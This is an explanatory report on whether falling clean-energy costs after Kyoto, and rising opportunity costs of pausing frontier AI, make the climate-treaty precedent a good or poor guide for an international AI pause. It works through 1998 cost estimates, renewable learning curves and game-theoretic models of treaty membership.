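# Falling clean-energy costs and rising AI pause costs: how far the climate precedent holds

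## What are climate agreements and AI pauses being compared on?

Climate agreements are treaties under which governments limit their greenhouse gas emissions, or at least state their plans for them. The best known are the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under a treaty to pause frontier AI, member countries would stop developing models more capable than today's. No government has signed such a treaty. Supporters of a pause look to the climate treaties because almost every country has joined them, even though cutting emissions costs money.

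The comparison may be flawed because delay may have helped climate agreements but could hinder an AI agreement. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper in the decades after Kyoto, which should have made a promise to cut emissions easier to keep. AI is becoming more useful, so it may become harder to promise to stop developing it.

### What Kyoto and Paris required

Both treaties build on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, which gave industrialised countries only a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. According to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, 37 of these countries and the European Community then took on binding targets, which averaged 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The list of Annex B parties to the Kyoto Protocol gives the United States a target of 93% of its base-year emissions,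 Japan 94%, Russia 100% and Australia 108%, so not every binding target required a cut. Countries could meet their targets partly by trading emission allowances, and the compliance system had an enforcement branch. Developing countries took on no new commitments.

Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, a guide for the United Nations' library of international law, describes the agreement as a middle way between Kyoto's negotiated targets and the looser Copenhagen Accord of 2009. Each country writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years, which the other countries expect to go further than the last. Almost all the duties are procedural. A country must prepare a plan, pursue domestic measures aimed at fulfilling it, and report on progress for others to review. It is not legally required to fulfil the plan, and the treaty text, reproduced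 in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Paris Agreement* (2016), refers to contributions that each party "intends to achieve". The shared goal is to hold warming well below 2°C, and Bodansky notes that the first round of plans did not put the world on course for it.

### What a pause would stop

A pause is an agreed halt to developing more capable frontier models, while people keep using existing ones. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in a 2023 debate could not agree on what "pause" meant, though they all thought AI was dangerous. They came closest to agreeing on a rough outline, in which governments would ban the largest models but allow smaller models and new uses of existing ones, perhaps under a regulator.

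*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) fills in that outline with a full draft treaty. The treaty works mainly by controlling compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need neither. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

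The limit is below the training compute of models that were already in use when Scher and colleagues wrote. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The draft would let people keep running DeepSeek-R1 but would ban training another model on that scale. Application-specific systems such as self-driving cars could also continue.

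The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can substitute for compute. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for three years, a developer who stayed under the limit could match the capability that required 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the start. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that under a compute cap alone, progress would continue through better algorithms and data, so the cap would slow AI development but not halt it.

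### Costs in money and costs in forgone gains

Abatement cost is what it costs to cut emissions. Analysts usually express it per tonne and measure it against whatever would have happened otherwise. CEEW's *Marginal abatement cost curve*, an explainer from an Indian research institute, defines the figure for a given measure as the net cost of avoiding one tonne, in present value, compared with the alternative. In simplified form:

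cost per tonne = (cost of the cleaner option − cost of the usual option) ÷ tonnes avoided

Suppose a family has to replace its gas boiler. A heat pump would cost $4,000 more over its lifetime, including fuel, and would avoid 40 tonnes of emissions, so the family would pay $100 per tonne avoided. If heat pumps become $3,000 cheaper, the cost per tonne falls to $25. If they become $5,000 cheaper, it falls to minus $25, and the family would save money by switching even if it didn't care about the climate. Real studies also find negative costs, and Climateworks Centre's *How to read a marginal abatement cost curve* explains that analysts draw them as boxes below the horizontal axis.

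A country has thousands of ways to cut emissions. If it takes the cheapest first, each further tonne costs more to cut. Its marginal abatement cost is the cost of the last tonne it cuts. The easy tonnes can become very cheap to cut while the hardest ones stay expensive.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. For example, an owner who leaves a flat empty for a year because the wiring might be unsafe gets no bill, but could lose $12,000 in rent. If rents in the area doubled, the same empty year would cost $24,000, even though the flat and its wiring hadn't changed.

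Pause cost is mostly of this second kind. It is what a country gives up by pausing, compared with continuing development. Existing models stay in use, so the country loses only what newer models would have added. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, giving up the American lead in AI and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors.

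The division between money and forgone gains is only approximate. Monitoring chips costs money, and a country that cuts emissions may lose industries as well as pay for wind farms. The more important difference is the effect of engineering progress. Abatement cost is the gap in cost between a clean option and a dirty one, so engineers narrow it by improving the clean option. Under a pause, improvements to AI increase the gains the country has agreed to forgo.

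Participation here means joining an agreement and accepting a real limit under it, because a country can sign a treaty while committing to very little. InforMEA's *Kyoto Protocol*, an entry in a database of environmental treaties, lists 192 parties, most of which, including China, had no target. The United States signed and had a target on paper but never ratified. Paris had 194 parties in January 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement*, but that number also overstates participation. Finke notes that only 57 parties had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline, and that the United States has twice invoked the withdrawal clause.

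### How writers on AI governance use the climate precedent

Climate is one of many precedents used in AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, as one model for international AI institutions, alongside civil aviation, the physics laboratory CERN and arms control. The lessons people draw from the climate case vary a good deal.

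Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, argues that governments should open talks on binding AI limits now, while experts still disagree about the danger. Perlo points out that governments held their first climate conference in 1995, years before the strong scientific consensus of 2001, and still needed 21 years of conferences to reach a Paris Agreement whose central cuts are non-binding. Perlo also takes a warning from the Kyoto Protocol, which never recovered from losing the United States after American politicians saw that their country would have to cap its emissions while China could go on burning coal. Perlo acknowledges that the analogy has limits, since a few countries control frontier AI and national security is a far greater concern for AI than for climate.

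Other comparisons look to climate agreements for ways to design an AI treaty. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (last updated February 2025) contrasts Kyoto's strict targets, which probably put some countries off, with the freedom under Paris, which probably drew countries in but lets them promise little. An AI treaty would face the same choice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses the 1992 climate convention as an example of a treaty that starts with general aims and leaves specific obligations to later protocols.

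Finke compares AI to nuclear and biological weapons in the size of the danger, and to environmental regulation in the short-term economic gains governments would give up. His survey of earlier agreements includes Paris, though his own interest is in how an AI agreement should end. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the existence of alternative technologies among the conditions for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The alternative to a more capable AI model is much less obvious. The nearest candidates are existing models and narrow, single-purpose systems, and how well they can replace it will directly affect the cost of a pause.

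Perlo argues for acting quickly because diplomats work slowly and AI advances fast. Whether a limit on AI becomes more or less expensive in the meantime is a separate issue.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that delay helps climate agreements and harms AI agreements runs as follows:

1. Abatement became cheaper after Kyoto.
2. Cheaper abatement made it easier for countries to participate in climate agreements.
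3. The cost of a pause rises as AI becomes more valuable.
4. So waiting, which helped climate agreements, hurts an AI agreement.

The last line is really a conclusion, but it needs support of its own, so it is worth treating as a further premise.

One test of whether abatement became cheaper is to compare what economists in the late 1990s expected Kyoto's cuts to cost with what emissions cuts cost later. Prices of solar power, wind power and batteries are the obvious evidence, but they cover only part of a country's emissions. According to the UNFCCC, zero-carbon options are becoming competitive in sectors that produce 25% of emissions. Costs in the remaining sectors also matter, especially to a government considering deep cuts.

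The link between cheaper abatement and participation is harder to establish. It would help to know whether countries accepted tighter limits after their own costs fell, and whether those with the cheapest clean energy accepted the tightest limits. Participation grew from a few dozen countries with targets under Kyoto to nearly two hundred with plans under Paris, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of cheap solar power because Paris also demanded less. Bodansky attributes the almost universal acceptance of Paris to its design, which let countries choose their own contributions and did not bind them to achieve those contributions.

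Testing the claim that pause costs rise requires evidence of how much newer models add beyond existing ones, and whether that amount is growing. Figures for the total value of AI are misleading here because much of that value would survive a pause. Part of what a country wants from a frontier model is an advantage over its rivals, so it loses less by pausing if they pause too. The expected cost also depends on whether governments believe forecasts of AI-driven growth. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. A finance minister who thinks such forecasts are hype will expect a pause to cost little, but may expect it to cost much more a few years later after coming to believe the same forecasts.

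The conclusion about waiting also depends on why clean energy became cheaper and what else changes while governments wait. If subsidies and emissions targets drove the fall in cost, then early action produced the benefit attributed to delay. Cost is also only one influence on political feasibility, which means whether the governments whose consent an agreement needs would accept a limit and keep to it. Scher and colleagues judge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they expect verification to become harder as AI chips spread. Governments might accept a higher pause cost if their fear of the danger grew faster than the cost did, so the comparison requires evidence on how both have changed and on what happened to other treaties when the cost of restraint changed.

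## How far has the cost of cutting emissions fallen since Kyoto, and why?

In 1998, a year after negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol, two parts of the US government published estimates of what it would cost the American economy. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's independent statistical agency, estimated a loss of up to $397 billion in 2010. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the president, estimated that the cost could be as little as $7 billion to $12 billion a year. These estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty, so how far the cost of cutting emissions appears to have fallen depends on which one is used as the starting point. Most of the gap between them had little to do with energy technology.

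### The 1998 estimates

EIA's *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* (1998), requested by the House science committee, covers six cases because nobody yet knew how the rules on emissions trading or forests would work. In the strictest, the United States would cut its energy-related carbon emissions to 7% below the 1990 level entirely by changing its own energy use. In the five looser cases, permits bought abroad, forests that absorb carbon, or cuts in other gases would meet part of the target. EIA expected emissions in 2010 to be 33% above the 1990 level without any limits, so even the loosest case, which allowed a 24% rise, required a cut from the projected level.

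EIA estimated a carbon price for each case. This is how much fossil fuel prices would have to rise, in proportion to the carbon in each fuel, to remove the last tonne needed to meet the target (EIA 1998), so it is an estimate of marginal abatement cost. EIA's prices are per tonne of carbon. Dividing them by 3.67 gives the price per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>, the unit most people now use, because 12 tonnes of carbon make 44 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>. The highest price, $348 per tonne of carbon, is $95 per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>, or a little under $200 in 2025 dollars.

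The GDP figures below come from *Climate Change* (2004), in which the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, compared the two estimates. Carbon prices are in 1996 dollars and GDP losses in 1992 dollars.

| Energy emissions compared with 1990 | Price per tonne of carbon, 2010 | Price per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>, 2010 | Total GDP loss, 2010 | GDP loss without adjustment costs, 2010 |
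|---|---|---|---|---|
| +24% | $67 | $18 | $96bn (1.0%) | $13bn |
| +14% | $129 | $35 | $161bn (1.7%) | $27bn |
| +9% | $163 | $44 | $188bn (2.0%) | $34bn |
| Same as 1990 | $254 | $69 | $292bn (3.1%) | $53bn |
| −3% | $294 | $80 | $327bn (3.5%) | $62bn |
| −7% | $348 | $95 | $397bn (4.2%) | $72bn |

The cost of avoiding the last tonne of carbon rises steeply as the target tightens. The strictest case required the country to avoid 542 million tonnes a year, about four and a half times the 122 million in the loosest case, and its last tonne cost about five times as much.

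### Why the two estimates were so far apart

The $397 billion figure was still in political use in 2002, when the chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality told a Senate committee that Kyoto would have cost the economy up to $400 billion. Two senators asked GAO to find out why this was so much higher than the CEA's estimate.

Adjustment costs are the largest reason the EIA and CEA estimates differ. When energy prices jump, some firms close and some workers spend time unemployed before the economy adjusts. EIA's estimate included those losses. The CEA used a model with a smooth transition to a new long-run path, so its estimate included only the lasting loss of productive capacity. On that narrower measure, EIA's strictest case costs $72 billion, so adjustment costs made up more than four-fifths of EIA's widely quoted figure.

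Trading accounts for most of the rest. EIA's strictest case had no trading, while the CEA's headline figures assumed that the United States could buy emissions reductions from countries where they were cheaper. GAO inferred from the CEA's other results that its estimate without trading would have been $54 billion to $60 billion. Trading among industrialised countries reduced that to between $23 billion and $26 billion. Adding key developing countries reduced it to $12 billion, and the estimate in the most permissive scenario was $7 billion.

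Some of those foreign permits were cheap because the economies of the former Soviet Union had shrunk in the 1990s, not because of clean energy. EIA expected the region's emissions in 2010 to be 165 million tonnes of carbon below the 1990 level as a result. That surplus equalled about 30% of the cut in EIA's strictest case for the United States.

A smaller difference was that EIA assumed economic growth of 2.3% a year and the CEA 2.1%, and a bigger economy has more emissions to cut. Excluding trading and adjustment costs, EIA's estimate is $72 billion and the CEA's is $54–60 billion, both less than 1% of GDP. Their estimates of the cost of cutting the last tonne of CO<sub>2</sub> still differed, at $95 for EIA and $52–55 for the CEA.

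The starting point therefore depends heavily on which estimate is used. Comparing cheap solar panels with the $400 billion figure exaggerates how much technology has changed, because better panels would not have removed most of that cost, though different treaty rules or a slower phase-in might have. The United States didn't ratify the treaty, so no one found out which estimate was closer. The best available check is to look at the technologies themselves.

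### What EIA expected of renewables

EIA expected American utilities to meet the target mainly by replacing coal with gas. In its worked example, electricity cost 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from an existing coal plant and 3.04 cents from a new gas plant. A carbon price of roughly $100 per tonne of carbon, or $27 per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>, would justify replacing the coal plant with the gas one.

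Renewables would arrive later and in smaller amounts. In the strictest case, renewables other than hydropower would supply 14% of American electricity in 2020, mostly from biomass and wind, compared with under 3% without limits. EIA projected only 0.56 gigawatts (GW) of solar photovoltaic capacity in 2020 without limits and 0.91 GW in the strictest case.

The United States added 34 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the latest annual cost survey from the intergovernmental International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). That is 37 times the total solar capacity EIA had projected for the country under the toughest emissions limits. The United States added this capacity without ever having accepted those limits.

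EIA also greatly overestimated the price. It assumed that solar plants would cost $3,185 per kilowatt once the technology had matured, even after a tax credit. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so this is about $6,500 in 2025 dollars. Dardour and colleagues put the 2025 average at $1,180 in the United States and $667 worldwide.

EIA's forecast for wind was much better. It thought turbines might approach $600 per kilowatt by 2020 in the strictest cases, or about $1,200 in 2025 dollars, and the world average for onshore wind in 2025 was $976. Its large mistake was about solar. Part of the reason may be that EIA's model lowered the cost of new technologies as builders gained experience, but solar's high cost meant that hardly any solar plants were built in the model, which in turn kept the cost high.

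### What happened to prices

The usual way to compare power plants is by levelised cost of electricity, the average lifetime cost of a unit of electricity from a new plant. It spreads the cost of building, financing and running the plant over everything the plant will generate. Dardour and colleagues report these world averages, all in 2025 dollars:

| Technology | 2010 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
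| Solar photovoltaic, per megawatt-hour | $408 | $44 | −89% |
| Onshore wind, per megawatt-hour | $114 | $33 | −71% |
| Offshore wind, per megawatt-hour | $208 | $78 | −63% |
| Large batteries, per kilowatt-hour of storage (installed cost) | $2,634 | $140 | −95% |

Not every clean technology followed. Over the same years the levelised cost of hydropower rose by 41% and that of geothermal power by 53%.

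To see what this does to abatement cost, take a new gas plant that produces electricity for $60 per megawatt-hour and emits 0.35 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> in the process. Suppose a utility builds a solar farm instead. At the 2010 price:

(408 − 60) ÷ 0.35 ≈ $990 per tonne avoided

That is about five times the carbon price in EIA's strictest case after inflation. At the 2025 price:

(44 − 60) ÷ 0.35 ≈ −$46 per tonne avoided

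The utility now saves money. The calculation holds the gas price fixed and ignores the difference in value between a megawatt-hour at noon and one at midnight, but no plausible correction would reverse a change of a thousand dollars.

Most countries with Kyoto targets had to meet them before solar power was cheap, which weakens the idea that cheap clean energy rescued the treaty. According to Dardour and colleagues, a solar plant cost $3,623 per kilowatt in 2012, the final year of the treaty's target period. That was more than five times the 2025 price. The cost was $2,192 per kilowatt in 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

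Costs are now levelling off. Building a solar plant became 6% cheaper in 2025, but the levelised cost of solar power stayed at $44 because the cost of capital rose and new plants produced slightly less electricity for their size. The cost of onshore wind fell by only 4%. Dardour and colleagues expect construction costs to fall by about another 40% for solar and 20% for onshore wind by 2035. Those reductions would be about half as large as the one since 2010 for solar, and a third as large for wind. Batteries are the exception, having become almost 30% cheaper in a single year.

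The global averages also depend heavily on China, which built close to two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity in 2025 and three-quarters of its new wind capacity. Without China, the average would be $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind.

More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 still produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. Some of that advantage came from the rising cost of building gas plants, which roughly doubled in the United States because of a turbine shortage caused partly by demand from data centres. More expensive gas plants lower the cost of cutting emissions because that cost is measured against the fossil power being replaced.

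### The learning curve

Economists often describe falling technology costs with a learning curve, which links the cost of a product to the total amount that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = C<sub>0</sub> × (Q ÷ Q<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−b</sup>

Here C<sub>0</sub> is the cost at the start, Q<sub>0</sub> is cumulative production at the start, and Q is cumulative production now. The exponent b measures how quickly the cost falls. Each time Q doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2<sup>−b</sup>, so the percentage saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is:

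learning rate = 1 − 2<sup>−b</sup>

Dardour and colleagues estimate a global learning rate of about 34% for solar plants, using installed capacity as the measure of production. This corresponds to a b of about 0.6. Imagine that the world has 10 GW of solar capacity and that a plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt:

| Doublings | Capacity | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 GW | $1,000 |
| 1 | 20 GW | $660 |
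| 2 | 40 GW | $436 |
| 3 | 80 GW | $287 |
| 4 | 160 GW | $190 |
| 5 | 320 GW | $125 |

Five doublings cut the cost by 87.5%. The real cost of building a solar plant fell by almost exactly that much, 88%, between 2010 and 2025.

The formula can also be applied to onshore wind, which has an estimated learning rate of 25%. World capacity in 2025 was 6.7 times the 2010 level, or about 2.7 doublings, so the formula gives a 55% fall in construction costs. The actual fall was 59%. This only checks that the curve fits, because the learning rate comes from historical project data.

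The table also helps explain the levelling off. The first doubling took 10 GW and the fifth took 160 GW. The world had 2,392 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025 and added 511 GW that year, so the next doubling would take nearly five years at the same pace. Even if the learning rate never changes, costs fall more slowly once an industry is large.

A learning curve is only a correlation, however. Production might reduce costs, but lower costs also lead people to buy more, and Dardour and colleagues include both effects in their model. Their regional estimates of solar's learning rate range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. European builders are unlikely to learn three times as fast as Brazilian ones. Europe's rate is probably higher because Europeans buy panels from Chinese factories that grew mostly by serving other customers, so costs in Europe fell a lot while Europe's own capacity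 doubled only a few times.

### What made solar cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, looked for the causes behind the correlation. They wrote the cost of a solar module as an equation whose variables include the module's efficiency, the amount and price of the silicon in it, the size of the factory and the share of manufactured cells that work. They calculated how much each variable contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012.

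Higher efficiency lowers the cost per watt by getting more power from the same area of panel. If a square metre of panel costs $100 and produces 100 watts, each watt costs $1. If engineers double the output to 200 watts without raising the panel's cost, each watt costs 50 cents. Kavlak and colleagues found that higher efficiency was the largest single contributor to the decline, accounting for almost 25% of it, and that many other changes accounted for the rest.

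Kavlak and colleagues also traced these changes to broader causes. Public and private research and development mattered most over the whole period. After 2001, economies of scale became nearly as important, as manufacturers moved to bigger factories. Learning by doing, in the narrow sense of workers and managers improving through practice, mattered less, so the name "learning curve" is slightly misleading. They also concluded that policies to expand the market played a key role, because the prospect of sales led firms to pay for research and build the larger factories.

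Governments had begun to create such markets before Kyoto's targets took effect. EIA noted that German wind producers were reportedly receiving 9 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s, and that Danish and Spanish producers received up to about 9 and 8 cents respectively. American wholesale prices were typically 2 to 4 cents. In 1997 Germany overtook the United States in wind capacity, although the United States has far more windy land. A German law of 2000 then guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for twenty years, when solar electricity cost many times more than coal power.

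A guaranteed price raises a project's revenue and also lowers its borrowing costs, because lenders charge less when they know what the project will earn. Borrowing costs matter for solar and wind farms because most of their lifetime cost comes at the start. Dardour and colleagues cite research finding that well-designed long-term contracts can reduce the levelised cost by 30–40% through cheaper finance alone.

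China later did the same thing on a much larger scale. It guaranteed prices for renewable power until it began moving producers to market prices in 2025, and its companies now own more than 90% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity. They built so many factories that module prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. Some manufacturers were selling modules close to or below cost, so part of the recent fall reflects thin profits and could reverse. Dardour and colleagues report that module prices rose 5% to 14% in the first quarter of 2026 as Chinese firms cut production.

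IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* attributes the fall in battery costs to similar causes: larger-scale manufacturing, better materials and more efficient production. Climate policy deserves less credit here, because phones and laptops created a market for lithium-ion batteries long before power companies wanted them.

### Why this was not a reward for waiting

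In the learning-curve formula, cost falls with cumulative production, Q, rather than with the passage of time. If every government had waited after Kyoto for solar power to become cheaper, Q would have grown slowly and the formula would predict only a small fall in cost. Laboratories would still have made some progress, and some people would have bought panels for satellites or remote farms. But the large factories needed customers, and for years most of those customers bought panels because government policies made it worthwhile.

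A single country, though, can save a good deal by waiting, but only if others build in the meantime. Suppose Germany and China pay for the first five doublings and a third country builds nothing until they have finished. In the example above, the third country pays $125 per kilowatt, while the early buyers paid up to $1,000.

Emissions cuts became cheaper because of early spending, not delay itself, and much of that spending came from a few governments that had no assurance others would follow. This weakens the contrast between climate and AI that the report began with. But crediting the Kyoto Protocol itself would go too far. Germany was subsidising wind before the treaty existed, and governments also wanted domestic industries and less imported fuel. Whether the lower costs then made countries more willing to accept limits is a separate question.

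### Where cutting emissions is still expensive

Levelised cost doesn't account for when electricity is generated, but a hospital needs power at night. Solar farms all generate at the same time of day, so as a country builds more of them, midday prices fall and grid operators sometimes have to turn panels off. About a quarter of the large-scale solar capacity that opened in 2025 came with batteries for this reason.

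Dardour and colleagues estimate that solar power available 95% of the time costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, but only at sites with very good sun. A project at Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates will combine 5.2 gigawatts of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a constant 1 gigawatt at about $70 per megawatt-hour. Wind with storage generally costs more, because calm weather can last for days and batteries typically run for only a few hours. Countries also need new power lines, and waits for permits and grid connections are delaying projects in Europe and the United States.

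The cost of solar power also depends on where the plant is built, because the panels have to be paid for in advance, usually with borrowed money, and financing costs vary by country. IRENA assumed a cost of capital of 3.8% in Europe and 12% in Africa. If a solar farm has the 2025 world-average construction cost, output and running costs, and lasts 25 years, its electricity costs about $37 per megawatt-hour at 3.8% and about $67 at 12%. Dardour and colleagues estimate that national conditions such as interest rates, inflation and the risk of government default explain 56% of the variation in financing costs, while the choice of technology explains 24%. Engineers can't do much about national conditions, and much of the growth in electricity demand will be in countries where financing is expensive.

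Some emissions don't come from power stations. Cement makers heat limestone, which gives off CO<sub>2</sub> as it breaks down, so a kiln run entirely on solar power would still emit CO<sub>2</sub>. Most steelmakers use coal both for heat and to strip oxygen from iron ore. Cheap electricity can help, for example by producing hydrogen to replace the coal, but the steelmaker also has to pay for a different kind of plant.

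A carbon price may achieve little when no good substitute exists, as in aviation. In the middle case of its range, which allowed emissions 9% above the 1990 level, EIA projected that jet fuel would cost 34 cents more per gallon in 2010 and that the efficiency of new aircraft would improve by 0.9% a year instead of 0.7%. Fuel use would fall by 6.6%, but almost entirely because people would fly 7.4% less. Batteries have improved greatly since then but are still too heavy for long-haul flights.

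These limits raise the cost of the last emissions cuts more than the cost of the first. In the earlier example, replacing gas with midday solar power saved $46 per tonne. If the utility needs solar power around the clock and pays the upper figure of $82 per megawatt-hour, each tonne costs about $63 to cut, and the utility still needs another source for the remaining 5% of the time. Emissions from planes, cement and steel come after that. In 1998, even EIA's loosest target carried a price of $18 per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>. Today, a government that promises a modest cut may save money by keeping its promise, but one that promises to eliminate its emissions still faces a large bill for the last part.

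## Does cheaper abatement make countries more likely to join, in theory?

In the simplest version of the model that economists use to study climate treaties, cheaper emissions cuts lead fewer countries to join, until the cuts become so cheap that nobody needs a treaty. Other versions give different results, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the remaining members would do if one country left.

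### The participation game

Economists borrowed the model from the study of cartels. Each firm in a cartel wants the others to hold back production while it sells as much as it likes. Countries face a similar temptation with climate treaties, because each pays the whole cost of its own emissions cuts while every country shares the benefit.

In the first stage of the game, each country decides whether to join. In the second, the members choose the cuts that maximise their combined welfare, while each outsider does whatever is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, assume that all countries are alike, so the model predicts how many will join but not which ones. They also assume that a country joins if it would do equally well inside or outside.

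A government thinking of leaving has to work out how the others would respond. In this model, the other countries stay in the treaty but choose their cuts again, no longer counting the benefit to the country that left.

### Why cheaper cuts can shrink a treaty

Karp and Simon illustrate the game with a simple case from the economist Scott Barrett. Suppose each of ten countries can cut its emissions by at most one unit. Each unit cut gives every country a benefit of 1 and costs the country that makes the cut c. If c is above 1, no country will cut on its own. The n members of a treaty together gain n from each unit that a member cuts, so they will cut if n is at least c.

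When c = 6.5, six members would together gain only 6 from each cut, so they wouldn't cut, but seven members would. Each of the seven gets 7 − 6.5 = 0.5, while each outsider gets 7 and bears no cost. No member leaves, because the other six would then stop cutting and the leaver would get nothing. An eighth country would get 1.5 by joining but gets 7 by staying out, so it stays out. Total welfare is 70 in benefits minus 45.5 in costs, or 24.5.

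If c falls to 3.5, a member of the seven-country treaty gets 3.5, but it would get 6 by leaving, because the other six would keep cutting. Countries therefore leave until only four remain. Those four stay because another departure would end the cuts. Total welfare is then 40 − 14 = 26.

The stable number of members is always c rounded up to a whole number, and total welfare is that number times (10 − c).

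| Cost of a cut, c | Countries that cut | Total welfare | Total welfare if all ten cut | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 | 70% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10, without a treaty | 91 | 91 | 100% |

When c falls from 6.5 to 3.5, the cost of cuts falls by almost half, but total welfare hardly rises because three fewer countries make them. When c falls again to 1.5, the world ends up worse off. Even a tiny fall in cost can reduce total welfare. At a cost of 6.01 there are seven members and total welfare is 27.9, but at exactly 6 one member can leave while the others keep making cuts, and welfare drops to 24.

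Each member stays in this treaty only because the others would stop cutting emissions if it left. That threat is credible when cuts are expensive, since the smaller group would be better off stopping. It stops being credible when cuts are cheap, because everyone knows the remaining members would gain by continuing.

*Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) found the same pattern for machines that remove CO<sub>2</sub> from the air. In its simulations with 100 countries, when the cost of removing a unit fell from 79.5 to 19.5 times the benefit to one country, the number of countries in a treaty on air capture fell from 80 to 20. Total welfare fell slightly, from 16,400 to 16,100.

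In the simple case, the treaty's size depends on the cost of a cut relative to its benefit, so a rise in climate damage would shrink the treaty as well. Some economists have concluded that countries cooperate least when cooperation would be most valuable. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, reject this as a general rule because the result depends on the particular costs and benefits the modeller assumes.

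The last row of the table is the most relevant to solar power. Once an emissions cut costs a country less than the country itself gains from it, as when midday solar power replaces a new gas plant, the country makes the cut with or without a treaty, so emissions can fall without more countries joining one.

### When cost has no effect on membership

The simple case assumes that every unit costs the same to cut, but real countries start with the cheapest cuts. Suppose instead that the marginal cost rises steadily from zero, reaching 1 after the first unit, 2 after the second, and so on. Cutting q units then costs q² ÷ 2 in total. An outsider stops at 1 unit, where the marginal cost equals its own benefit. Each member of an n-member treaty stops at n units.

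With three members and seven outsiders, countries cut 16 units in total, and each member gets 16 − 4.5 = 11.5. If one member left, the other two would cut only 2 units each, and the total would fall to 12. The leaver would get 12 − 0.5 = 11.5, so it would gain nothing by leaving. In a treaty of four, each member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving, so the treaty is not stable.

If abatement becomes half as expensive, every country cuts twice as much and all these payoffs double. This doesn't change whether a country does better by staying or leaving, so the treaty still has three members. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, shows that the cost and damage parameters always cancel out in this version. Cheaper technology still helps the climate, but it doesn't lead more countries to join. With ten countries, the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation,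 whatever abatement costs.

Karp and Simon prove more generally that no stable treaty has more than three members if marginal cost rises at a constant or increasing rate and each country would make at least some cuts on its own. The treaty in the simple case can exceed this limit, with seven members, because no country there would cut anything by itself.

Membership can still grow for reasons other than cost. Harstad considers a treaty whose members give only partial weight, w, to one another's benefits when they choose their cuts. The treaty can hold up to 1 + 2 ÷ w members, which is three at full weight and nine at a weight of one quarter. A lower weight allows more members because the treaty demands less of each one, so each has less to gain by leaving. The cost of abatement doesn't appear in the formula, so a change from strict targets to voluntary plans, like the one between Kyoto and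 Paris, could attract many more countries even if clean energy had not become cheaper.

Countries also negotiate more than once. Karp and Sakamoto model governments that can abandon a treaty and start again. Small treaties collapse quickly because each member hopes to be an outsider next time. A large one can eventually form and last, but only if governments believe that a good treaty is possible but hard to get. If they expected another soon, they would leave the one they had.

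### When cheaper technology enlarges the treaty

Karp and Simon also show that much larger treaties become stable if the marginal cost curve flattens out at some point. If marginal cost rises as in the previous example up to 4 units, then only one-ninth as fast beyond that, four members would cut 4 units each, while five would cut 13 each. The fifth country joins because its entry leads the others to cut so much more.

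To hold all ten countries, though, the curve would have to become 64 times flatter after the ninth unit, and the tenth country's entry would have to raise each member's cut from 9 units to 73. Karp and Simon warn that such cost curves might be difficult to design in practice. Cheap solar power has mostly reduced the cost of the earlier cuts, not the last ones. If costs still rise ever more steeply towards the last cuts, the model still predicts a small treaty.

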